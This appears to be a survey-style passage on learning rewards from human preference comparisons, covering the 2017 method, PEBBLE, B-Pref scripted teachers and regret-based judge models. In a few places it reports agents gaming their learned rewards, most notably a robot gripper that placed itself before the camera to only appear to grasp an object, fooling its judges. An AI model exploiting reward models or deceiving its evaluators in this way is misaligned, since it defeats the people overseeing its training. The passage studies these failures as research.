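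This kind of help can also backfire. In later experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a judge of Montezuma's Revenge penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, their judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart.

The scores also depend heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the 2017 algorithm with one that estimates the value of each action. With synthetic labels alone, the score rose from 0 to 1,600 in Enduro but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider. They also used more labels (6,800 instead of 5,500) and changed other details, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a bad score in one of these games is weak evidence that the learned reward was bad.

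The results with human answers deserve some caution because each curve comes from a single run. Learned rewards made training more variable, so a gap between one human run and the average of several synthetic runs could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, judged two of the robot tasks, and the Hopper robot's progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. The evidence that people can train these agents is strong, since it worked across many tasks, but there is much weaker evidence for how useful each human answer is.

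The human judges saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and the labour for 5,000 answers about $36, assuming the US minimum wage.

### Teaching a backflip

The method is most useful when nobody has a reward function. The researchers showed this by teaching the one-legged Hopper robot to do backflips, using 900 queries and less than an hour of their own time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended on its height and movement.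 The handwritten reward also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

The researchers used 800 queries to teach another robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The Enduro agent stayed level for much of each episode, although changes in the background confused it. A code repository with the same name as OpenAI's post, *learning from human preferences*, reproduced the Enduro behaviour with human answers and trained a Pong agent on synthetic ones.

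These tasks had no true reward, so people could assess the results only by watching them. The same people chose the goal and supplied the answers, which left little room for misunderstanding about what counted as a good flip. Appearances can still mislead a judge. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth.

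### Removing parts of the system

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. They used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. In separate tests, they chose queries at random, used one reward network instead of three, dropped the penalty on large weights, shortened the robot clips to a single time step, replaced comparisons with the true total score of each clip, and collected all the labels at the start.

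When labels were collected only at the start of training, the agent could learn the wrong behaviour. In Pong, for example, it sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to win them, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues explain that after the feedback stops, the agent reaches situations that no judge has seen, where the reward model's estimates can be wrong. If the estimates are too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out.

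Ibarz and colleagues found the same problem when they took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them. In three of nine games, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and their predicted reward rose while their actual score collapsed. When judges kept giving feedback during training, they could mark down an exploit once it became common, and the problem did not persist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that later studies confirmed the need to keep updating the reward model.

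A reward model may depend on the agent it was trained with. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a Half-Cheetah agent and a reward model together, then used the reward model to train a new agent from scratch. When they gave the original agent more training between rounds of questions, with the same number of comparisons, it improved but the new agent got worse. They suspect that the extra training filled the data with clips of good running and left the reward model with little information about the clumsy movements of an untrained agent.

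The same study found a benefit of ensembles unrelated to choosing queries. In a small two-room world, some single reward networks gave spuriously high rewards to places the original agent had rarely visited, and new agents went there. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

The other changes to the 2017 system had smaller effects. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true scores, probably because the scale of the scores varied widely. In Atari, where the team reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better. Comparing single time steps was much less informative than comparing clips, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons.

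### What the equations assume

The formula and the loss contain several assumptions about judges, most of which the survey treats as standard in the field. These assumptions caused few problems in games and robot tasks with a clear goal, but they are harder to defend when a policy affects several people.

The method assumes that a single number can describe how good each step is. In the junction example, a reward that counts cars cannot rank an even split above both of the lopsided ones. The number also carries less information about size than it seems to, because, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, a judge gives the same answer to 10 points against 11 as to 10 against 100. The model can learn the difference only indirectly, from how often judges make mistakes or from other pairs with rewards in between. In Seaquest, their agents never learned to bring rescued divers to the surface, partly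 because the comparisons did not show how much more that was worth than shooting enemies.

Another assumption is that the value of a clip is the sum of the values of its steps. A sum can still express a preference for steadiness, provided that each step can be judged separately. Under the instructions for a robot arm, being near the target for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a middling distance. If the distances are 0 and 2 in one clip and 1 and 1 in the other, a penalty equal to the distance gives both clips a total of 2. Squaring the distance gives totals of 4 and 2, which matches the instructions.

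Turn-taking at the junction does not meet that condition. A driver's complaint may also depend on events before the clip began, which judges in 2017 were told to ignore. Those instructions brought the judges' task closer to what the formula assumes. Later experiments with a delivery task examined whether people judge clips by summing rewards without such instructions.

The formula also assumes one level of noise for everyone. The survey writes the general version with a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which multiplies each score:

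$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_1 - R_2)}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the partial returns. With A ahead by 2 points, a careless judge with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 73% of the time, and a careful one with $\beta = 2$ picks it 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues in effect set $\beta$ to 1 for every judge and every pair, and added the same 10% of random answers. A careless judge's mistakes therefore pull on the reward model as hard as a careful judge's considered choices. Estimating $\beta$ is difficult because doubling it has the same effect as doubling all the rewards, so researchers need some comparisons for which they already know the reward.

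Discarding every "can't tell" answer assumes that nothing is lost. That is reasonable if the judge is confused, which is what the button was for. The instructions mention pendulums that had swung off the side of the screen, and Atari judges were asked to use the button as little as possible. But at the junction, a judge might understand both clips and still feel unable to weigh one road against the other. The reward model still ranks the two clips, using the answers of judges who did choose.

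Finally, the equations model all the answers as coming from a single judge. Each record holds two clips and an answer, but doesn't identify who gave it. Christiano and colleagues list mistakes, "inconsistency between different contractors labeling the same run", and the uneven pace of the work as possible reasons that human answers did worse than synthetic labels in most Atari games. They suggest that a better process for outsourcing the labels might help.

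That was a sensible response in their setting. Every contractor had the same instructions, such as to shoot enemy ships and avoid getting shot, and the game's score could settle most disputes. At the junction, two people who live on different roads could both correctly follow the instruction to pick the clip where better things happen and still disagree. A better labelling process would not remove that disagreement. Zhou and Biyik had a similar problem when they trained on crowd workers' answers. None of their five methods predicted the answers well, which they attribute to differences in the workers' preferences.

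According to the survey, the standard approach does not specify whose preferences the system should follow. But the loss function determines how the judges' preferences are combined. If half the judges choose A and half choose B, the total loss is the same as if everyone had pressed "It's a tie".

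## PEBBLE and the scripted teachers used to test it

The 2017 system needed many human answers, for two reasons. Its first questions showed people the aimless movements of an untrained policy, which are hard to judge. Its learning algorithms also discarded experience after each update, so the agent had to generate a lot of new behaviour to improve. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both problems while keeping the 2017 reward model and loss almost unchanged. The method became a common baseline for later work.

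### Exploring first and reusing old experience

PEBBLE begins with a stage in which nobody answers any questions. For its first 10,000 time steps, the agent tries to reach states unlike those it has already visited. The goal is to maximise the entropy of the states,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s)\big],$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its time over many different states. Estimating $p(s)$ is impractical when a state consists of dozens of numbers, so the algorithm uses distances instead. It gives the agent a temporary reward of

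$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ in the agent's stored experience. States in a crowded region earn little and isolated ones earn more.

This saves queries because the first clips the teacher sees show varied, fairly coherent movements, so each answer gives more information about the goal. At the junction, an agent exploring this way would let a long queue build up on one road and then on the other, so judges could compare situations that random switching would rarely produce.

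After this stage, the agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn from behaviour produced by earlier versions of the policy. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this kind of algorithm because their reward kept changing. The reward stored with each step goes out of date whenever the reward model changes.

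PEBBLE solves this by relabelling, which means recalculating the reward for every step in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. This takes computing time but no human time, and it lets each new answer affect what the agent learns from all its stored experience. The agent then needs less new experience, and so fewer questions, to reach a given level of performance.

### Results and query counts

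Lee and colleagues first tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, a program that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. In three simulated tasks (a running Cheetah, a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped), PEBBLE with 1,400 queries performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. With as many as 2,100 queries, this version still performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

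PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window or pressing a button. These tasks needed many more answers, with budgets that ranged from 2,500 to 10,000 queries for four of them and reached 50,000 for the other two. A program can easily answer 50,000 queries, but a person would need about 40 to 70 hours at the three to five seconds per query that contractors took in 2017.

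On Quadruped, relabelling greatly improved performance, and the exploration stage improved it further. The exploration stage also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on Quadruped and Walker, so its benefit doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

The researchers then acted as teachers themselves, spending at most an hour on each task. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers, Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50. The backflip had taken 900 in 2017. These results are impressive, but the teachers had designed the system and knew exactly what they wanted from it.

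In another experiment, an agent trained on Walker's standard reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. The researchers used 200 human answers to teach it to use both legs. A scripted teacher based on the standard reward would not have penalized the one-legged walk.

### Teachers with built-in flaws

A teacher that never makes a mistake is a generous test. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote a scripted teacher with adjustable flaws, for use as a shared benchmark. Given two segments of $H$ steps, it follows these rules:

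1. If the better segment's total true reward is below a threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a segment at random, using the probabilities below.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability $\epsilon$.

The probability of picking segment $i$ over segment $j$ is

$$P(\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^j_t, a^j_t)\right)}.$$

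The coefficient $\beta$ is again the rationality coefficient, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted, meaning it gives more weight to the end of the clip. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get about 65% of the weight. Setting both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 1 gives the 2017 formula, with the true reward in place of the learned one.

The thresholds for skips and ties rise as the agent improves, because each is 10% of what the current policy earns per segment on average. If the policy earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 points per 50-step segment, so each threshold is 2.5 points.

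Lee and colleagues tested one flaw at a time, using $\beta = 1$ for random error, $\epsilon = 0.1$ for mistakes and $\gamma = 0.9$ for short-sightedness. Wrong answers from random error or mistakes often hurt both PEBBLE and PrefPPO, the PPO version of the 2017 method. Skips and ties did little harm. On Quadruped, they even led to better results than the perfect teacher did, perhaps because the perfect teacher names a winner even when two segments are almost equally good.

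When the teacher got 10% of its answers wrong, adding the 2017 correction for careless answers made only a marginal difference to PEBBLE's results on Walker.

The benchmark presents these losses as graphs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) has numbers for similar teachers. The table gives its results for Walker with 1,000 labels, as a fraction of the performance from training on the true reward:

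| Teacher | PEBBLE | PrefPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Mistakes | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Random error | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Short-sighted | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Skips | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Ties | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Mistakes did the most damage to both methods. PEBBLE's standard deviations across its ten runs were 0.16 to 0.21, so most of the gaps in its column could be due to chance. PrefPPO's loss from mistakes is more convincing, because its standard deviations were below 0.06.

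Researchers also define the teachers' flaws differently. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the teacher that skips queries discards a random 10% of pairs, which loses a few labels of every kind. The B-Pref version discards pairs in which both segments are poor, which removes most of the information about how bad the agent's behaviour can get. A good result with one of these teachers doesn't imply a good result with the other.

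### Recovering a known reward

Scripted teachers are useful because the researcher knows the true reward. The researcher can measure how well an agent does on that reward, repeat the experiment ten times and change one flaw in the teacher at a time, none of which is practical with human judges.

The main B-Pref score measures the policy, and a good policy can come from a poor reward model. Lee and colleagues also compared learned rewards with true ones and found that the two matched reasonably well. But they made the comparison on the behaviour of policies trained with those same reward models, where the models had the most relevant data.

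A retraining test, which trains new agents on the learned reward model, is harder to pass. The reward models that McKinney and colleagues trained on Half-Cheetah failed it, especially when the original agent had been trained for longer. Their system closely resembled PEBBLE, with SAC and relabelling but no exploration stage. They trained 50 new agents at each setting, so the result is much more reliable than one from a single run.

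The failure is surprising because the conditions were favourable. The scripted teacher chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, as the learner assumed, and the true reward was little more than forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so neither unusual judges nor a complicated goal can explain it. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that fails this test has learned a policy, with the reward model as an aid, and shouldn't count as having learned a reward. Extra training did no such harm in a small grid world, so the problem isn't universal.

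*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a related failure in a simulated feeding task. Compared with rewards learned from perfect answers, rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states that agents reached later. A close match on the training data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is right.

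This matters for fairness when a policy rarely visits the situations that are worst for one group. Suppose the original junction controller kept both queues short. Its reward model would have had little data about long queues, so a new controller trained on that model might leave cars on one road waiting for a very long time.

### What scripted teachers leave out

Scripted teachers provide no evidence about whether people judge by adding up rewards, because the programmer has assumed that people do. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three ways its scripted labels differ from realistic human ones: the form of the answers, the limited number people can supply, and noise. Adding flaws to a scripted teacher addresses only the noise.

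The flaws are also all departures from a single correct ranking. B-Pref calls a skipped pair "incomparable", meaning that neither segment is any good. Unlike the teachers of Drago and colleagues, a B-Pref teacher never skips a pair on the grounds that the objectives conflict. If its hidden reward counts cars, segment A (9 and 1) beats segment B (4 and 4), so a preference for B can only be an error.

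Scripted teachers can represent people who disagree if each has a different hidden reward. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives each simulated user a separate reward and then applies all five flaws to every query. Researchers can tell disagreement from error because they know each user's reward. However, each user still judges by a single total, so this approach does not represent an unresolved conflict within one person's judgment.

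### Changing the queries, the planning and the reward model

Researchers have since replaced several parts of PEBBLE. SENIOR changes how the system chooses queries, UBP2 adds planning, and SP3O removes the reward model. All three still assume that one scalar reward determines which behaviour is better.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of clips that should be easy to tell apart. It first favours clips in which the robot's hand moves around instead of staying in one place, then picks pairs from these in which the hand moves in clearly different directions. It also adds a bonus for visiting states that are common in the preference data but rare in the agent's recent experience, which steers exploration towards behaviour that the teacher seems to like.

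On six robot-arm tasks, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. A version of SENIOR built on a different method reached nearly 100% on a door-locking task with 250 answers, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Ni and colleagues designed the query rule to help human judges, but a scripted teacher answered the queries, and a program can compare near-identical clips as easily as very different ones. The improvement must have come from something other than easier comparisons, such as clips that give more information about the task. It is still unknown whether people would make fewer mistakes on these pairs.

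Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent plan ahead. It learns to predict how the environment responds to its actions, imagines several possible futures and scores each one by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\right).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ is the predicted value of everything after the last imagined step. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the later value, and the $\lambda$ terms weight each kind of uncertainty. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. Because uncertainty raises the score, the agent seeks out situations where it has something to learn. Once the budget for answers runs out, it follows an ordinary learned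 policy instead of planning.

On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the course of training, compared with 63% for a version with neither the uncertainty terms nor UBP2's rule for choosing queries. Two methods that do not plan averaged 61% and 62%. Removing only the query rule lowered UBP2's average to 69%. Removing only the uncertainty about the reward left it at 75.5%, so exploring uncertain rewards helped very little, at least with a perfect scripted teacher.

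Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train the policy without a reward model. The system asks several evaluators about the same pair and records the fraction $p$ who prefer the first segment. It then inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much better that segment is:

$$D = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 88% of evaluators prefer segment A to segment B, $D$ is about 2. The algorithm then changes the probabilities of the actions in the two segments, making larger changes when $D$ is further from zero, and limits how much the policy can change at once. SP3O did better than three other methods that also don't use reward models in most tests on robot control and language models, and its lead grew as tasks got longer.

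Assmus and colleagues do without a reward model, but they still assume that evaluators add up a hidden reward over the segment, then add an estimate of what the policy will earn afterwards. This is more realistic in one respect, because a judge at the junction could take account of the queues left at the end of a clip. But the method still can't distinguish an even split between firm opposing views from guesswork, because $D$ is zero in both cases and the pair has no effect on the policy.

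### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Most tests of unreliable teachers spread the errors evenly over all pairs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the chance of a wrong answer depend on what the two segments contain. If $T$ is the probability that an accurate teacher prefers the first segment and $N$ is the chance of an error on that particular pair, the flawed teacher prefers the first segment with probability

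$$T(1-N) + (1-T)N.$$

In one version, $N$ is higher when the segments look alike. In another, it depends on how forcefully the robot moves. In a third, the errors fall on the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain.

They tested these teachers mainly with *RIME* (2024), a method for filtering out wrong answers. It keeps answers that roughly match the reward model's predictions and reverses some of those that strongly contradict them. When 10% of answers were wrong, patterned errors led to worse results than evenly spread ones in 83% of comparisons. The effect depended on the task. With 30% wrong answers, errors on the hardest pairs cut the Cheetah's return from 473 to 182, but the Walker's return was higher with these errors than with evenly spread ones.

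Filtering out errors did not reliably help. Li and colleagues compared RIME, which does this, with PEBBLE and two other methods that do not. In 94% of cases for Cheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped, RIME was not consistently the best of the four.

Li and colleagues also used AI models that can interpret images in place of scripted teachers. The smallest got 46% of its answers wrong in a pole-balancing task, yet the agent learned far more from it than from a scripted teacher with the same error rate. Most of its errors involved nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little damage. The two larger models made fewer errors but didn't show the same advantage. Li and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out how often people's errors follow a pattern.

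An answer that fits such a pattern may not be an error. Suppose 30% of the judges at the junction always choose the more even segment, while the rest choose the one that moves more cars. The two groups often agree, and conflict mainly when a segment moves more cars by neglecting one road. If the reward used to check the answers counts only cars, the minority's answers look like patterned noise. A filter like RIME could reverse some of those answers, and the better it worked, the less evidence of the disagreement would remain in the training data.

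## The delivery-task study of what people compare

Scripted teachers are programmed to add up rewards, but people may judge differently. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this by asking people to compare short routes driven by a delivery van. They compared the usual partial-return assumption, which Christiano and colleagues built into the 2017 system, with the idea that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, given what it could have achieved.

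### Partial return and regret

For two segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the usual partial-return formula is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big),$$

where $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

The alternative needs two more quantities. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it always acts optimally. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts optimally after that. The gap between them is the cost of choosing $a$, and the regret of a segment is the sum of these costs:

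$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Regret is zero if every action in the segment is optimal and positive otherwise. The judge tends to prefer the segment with less of it:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

When chance plays no part in what happens, the values of the intermediate states cancel and the sum becomes

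$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Partial return is therefore one of three terms. The other two measure how good the agent's situation was at the start and end.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and finishes heading straight for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car starts with a crash likely and gets away with a scrape. Here are some invented values:

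| | Value at start | Reward in clip | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Judges who compared partial returns would choose the car heading for the wall 99% of the time, because nothing bad has happened to it yet, while judges who compared regret would almost never choose it.

The same problem arises whenever the reward stays constant until the end, as in chess or a race to a goal. If the reward is −1 per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both score −2, but they have regrets of 0 and 4 respectively.

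Both formulas give the same answer if the segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task, and involve no randomness. Partly for this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated judges that compare whole trajectories instead of segments, even though it is harder to work out which actions in a long trajectory led to the preference.

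### What perfect data can reveal

Suppose a judge follows one of these formulas exactly and labels every possible pair of segments as often as we like. Knox and colleagues call the formula identifiable if every reward function that best fits these labels has the same optimal policies as the judge's own reward, even if the two rewards differ in other ways.

The study proves that regret is identifiable, meaning that any reward that reproduces the judge's ranking of segments leads to the same optimal policies. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked segments are the optimal ones. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, and an optimal policy takes only those actions.

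Partial return can fail even when the judge never makes a mistake. One proof uses a single choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble. The gamble has a 50% chance of losing 10 points and a 50% chance of winning a prize of either 9 or 11 points.

| | Prize of 9 | Prize of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of gambling | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best action | Safe | Gamble |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
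| Ranking by regret | Safe, then win and loss tied | Win and loss tied, then safe |

Partial return gives the same ranking in both columns, so a learner can infer a prize of 9 when the true prize is 11, fit every label, and then play safe when it should gamble. Regret gives a different ranking in each column. With a prize of 11, gambling is optimal and has no regret even when it loses, while playing safe gives up 0.5 points on average. With a prize of 9, playing safe has no regret and gambling gives up 0.5 points on average.

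A judge's mistakes can help a learner that uses partial return, because how often they occur depends on the size of the prize. Under the logistic formula, a judge would choose the safe result over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were 11. But a learner would need a huge number of answers about the same pair to detect the difference, and people would have to make mistakes at exactly those rates. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for an algorithm to depend on such a precise pattern of errors.

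They also ran simulations with gambles, using 3,000 comparisons per task. Learning from regret produced near-optimal policies in all ten tasks under each of four settings. Learning from partial return failed in all ten tasks when the gamble paid either 1,000 or −50, with or without noise in the labels.

Noise does not help when episodes vary in length, because comparisons of equally long segments leave the zero point of the reward unknown. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes no label, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and gets more reward by never reaching the goal. The 2017 team had removed early endings. Knox and colleagues instead included some segments that end early and set the reward after the end to 0, which fixes the zero point. This assumes that judges place no value on the time after a task ends, which may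 be wrong if finishing frees the agent to do something else useful.

Another difficulty with one-step segments is that they contain no information about the discount factor. Suppose one action earns 1 point now, and another earns nothing now but 2 points on the next step. Waiting is worth 1.8 points with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.8 with a factor of 0.4. A judge who goes by partial return labels the two single steps the same way in both cases. This matters for chatbots because their developers usually collect comparisons of single answers, each of which counts as one step.

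All these results are about a single reward, and recovering a separate reward for each affected party is a different problem.

### Judging a delivery van

The proofs show which kind of judge would be most informative. To learn how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and paid them $5 each. Participants first learned the rules by driving a van around small maps. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either event ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1, and a roadblock took $1 away.

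Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments on a ten-by-ten map. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most places.

The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 labels from 50 people. These exclusions removed about two-thirds of the participants, and those who remained may have been better at thinking ahead than typical crowd workers.

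The next table compares how well each formula predicted labels it was not fitted to. The last column converts the loss into the probability the formula typically gave the judge's actual answer.

| | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, reward and end | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret did slightly better, but neither formula predicted individual choices well. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagreed, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

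The last row, perhaps the most informative, comes from a formula that can give any weight to the value at the start, the reward in the segment and the value at the end. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People seem to have cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but to have only partly adjusted for where it started. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as the 2017 system did, did not change the fit of any formula.

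The instructions may have encouraged this way of judging. Participants were told that the goal was to maximise the van's profit, which gave them a reason to think about the rest of the trip. Judges in 2017 were told to consider only what they saw in the clips. The delivery task is therefore good evidence that people can take the future into account, but weaker evidence that they always do.

Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the human labels and tested the resulting policies. Both formulas always led to near-optimal driving with at least 181 labels, but the regret formula did so more often with 18 to 91 labels.

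The gap between the two models was much larger with the first 1,437 labels. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, regret scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7. Those labels included no segments that ended early, and when the researchers removed only such segments from the full data, they got the same two scores. The low partial return score therefore came from the unknown zero point of the reward, and is weak evidence about how people judge.

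In simulations on 100 random maps, the same formula was used to generate the labels and to learn from them. With 30 labels, regret led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps, and partial return did so on 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. Regret is therefore the better choice if judges roughly follow it. However, assuming regret when the labels came from partial return did more harm than the opposite mistake.

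### What the judge has to know

To judge by regret, a person must recognise optimal behaviour. This requires some idea of how the environment responds to actions and how well the best possible agent would do from each state. At the junction, a judge would have to know how quickly cars arrive and how an ideal controller would clear the queues. The judge must also value good decisions over good luck. In the gambling example, this means being indifferent between winning and losing if the decision was the same.

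The learning algorithm also needs to know the optimal values, which change whenever the learned reward changes. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again after each update by working out in advance what 70 policies would do. The algorithm then estimated the optimal value from whichever of these policies did best under the current reward. This was manageable for a small map and a reward with six weights, but it is much harder for a robot or a video game.

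Judges may also not expect the agent to behave optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. Someone who assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, but if the trained car drives imperfectly, following that preference may send it over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy the judge believes the agent will follow.

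In the study with human participants, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their labels. In simulations, judges who assumed an optimal agent often produced worse policies than judges with more realistic expectations. On this account, the ideal judge accurately predicts what the agent will be able to do after training, which is difficult for a crowd worker who has seen only a few clips.

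Assmus and colleagues propose SP3O, a method that adds an estimate of later reward to the partial return. They argue that their judges need much less knowledge than regret requires and can learn some of it from the clips. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the look-ahead idea to unfinished reasoning by language models. It assumes that people imagine how the reasoning will probably continue, so they may prefer one of two unfinished attempts even when neither has earned any reward.

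### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people don't judge by partial return, it is puzzling that systems built on that assumption work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The usual training procedure looks for any function whose sums over the two segments predict the labels. If judges go by regret, that function is the optimal advantage,

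$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

This is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

The software then treats these numbers as rewards. If they are exact, the optimal policies stay the same, because an agent can earn a total of 0 from any state by always taking the best action, and it cannot earn more. The discount factor also stops mattering. Learning can be faster, because the agent receives the penalty for a bad decision at once instead of several steps later.

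A learned advantage is only an approximation, though, and its zero point may be wrong. If every value is 0.1 too high, the delivery van could earn 0.1 points for each good move. If some route back to the same place then has a positive total, the van can drive in circles forever instead of delivering. If every such loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going.

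Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small maps, comparing agents that used the advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the total reward around loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including zero-reward steps after the end of an episode brought the best action's advantage closer to 0 but did not eliminate the error.

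The distinction also matters when the environment changes. If the city adds a lane to one road, a reward for letting cars through still makes sense, but the old advantages may not, because they depend on what the best controller could do with the old layout.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. The usual training method treats each answer as a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the labels measure only immediate reward, but it makes more sense if they measure advantage, which already includes the value of what a good answer makes possible later.

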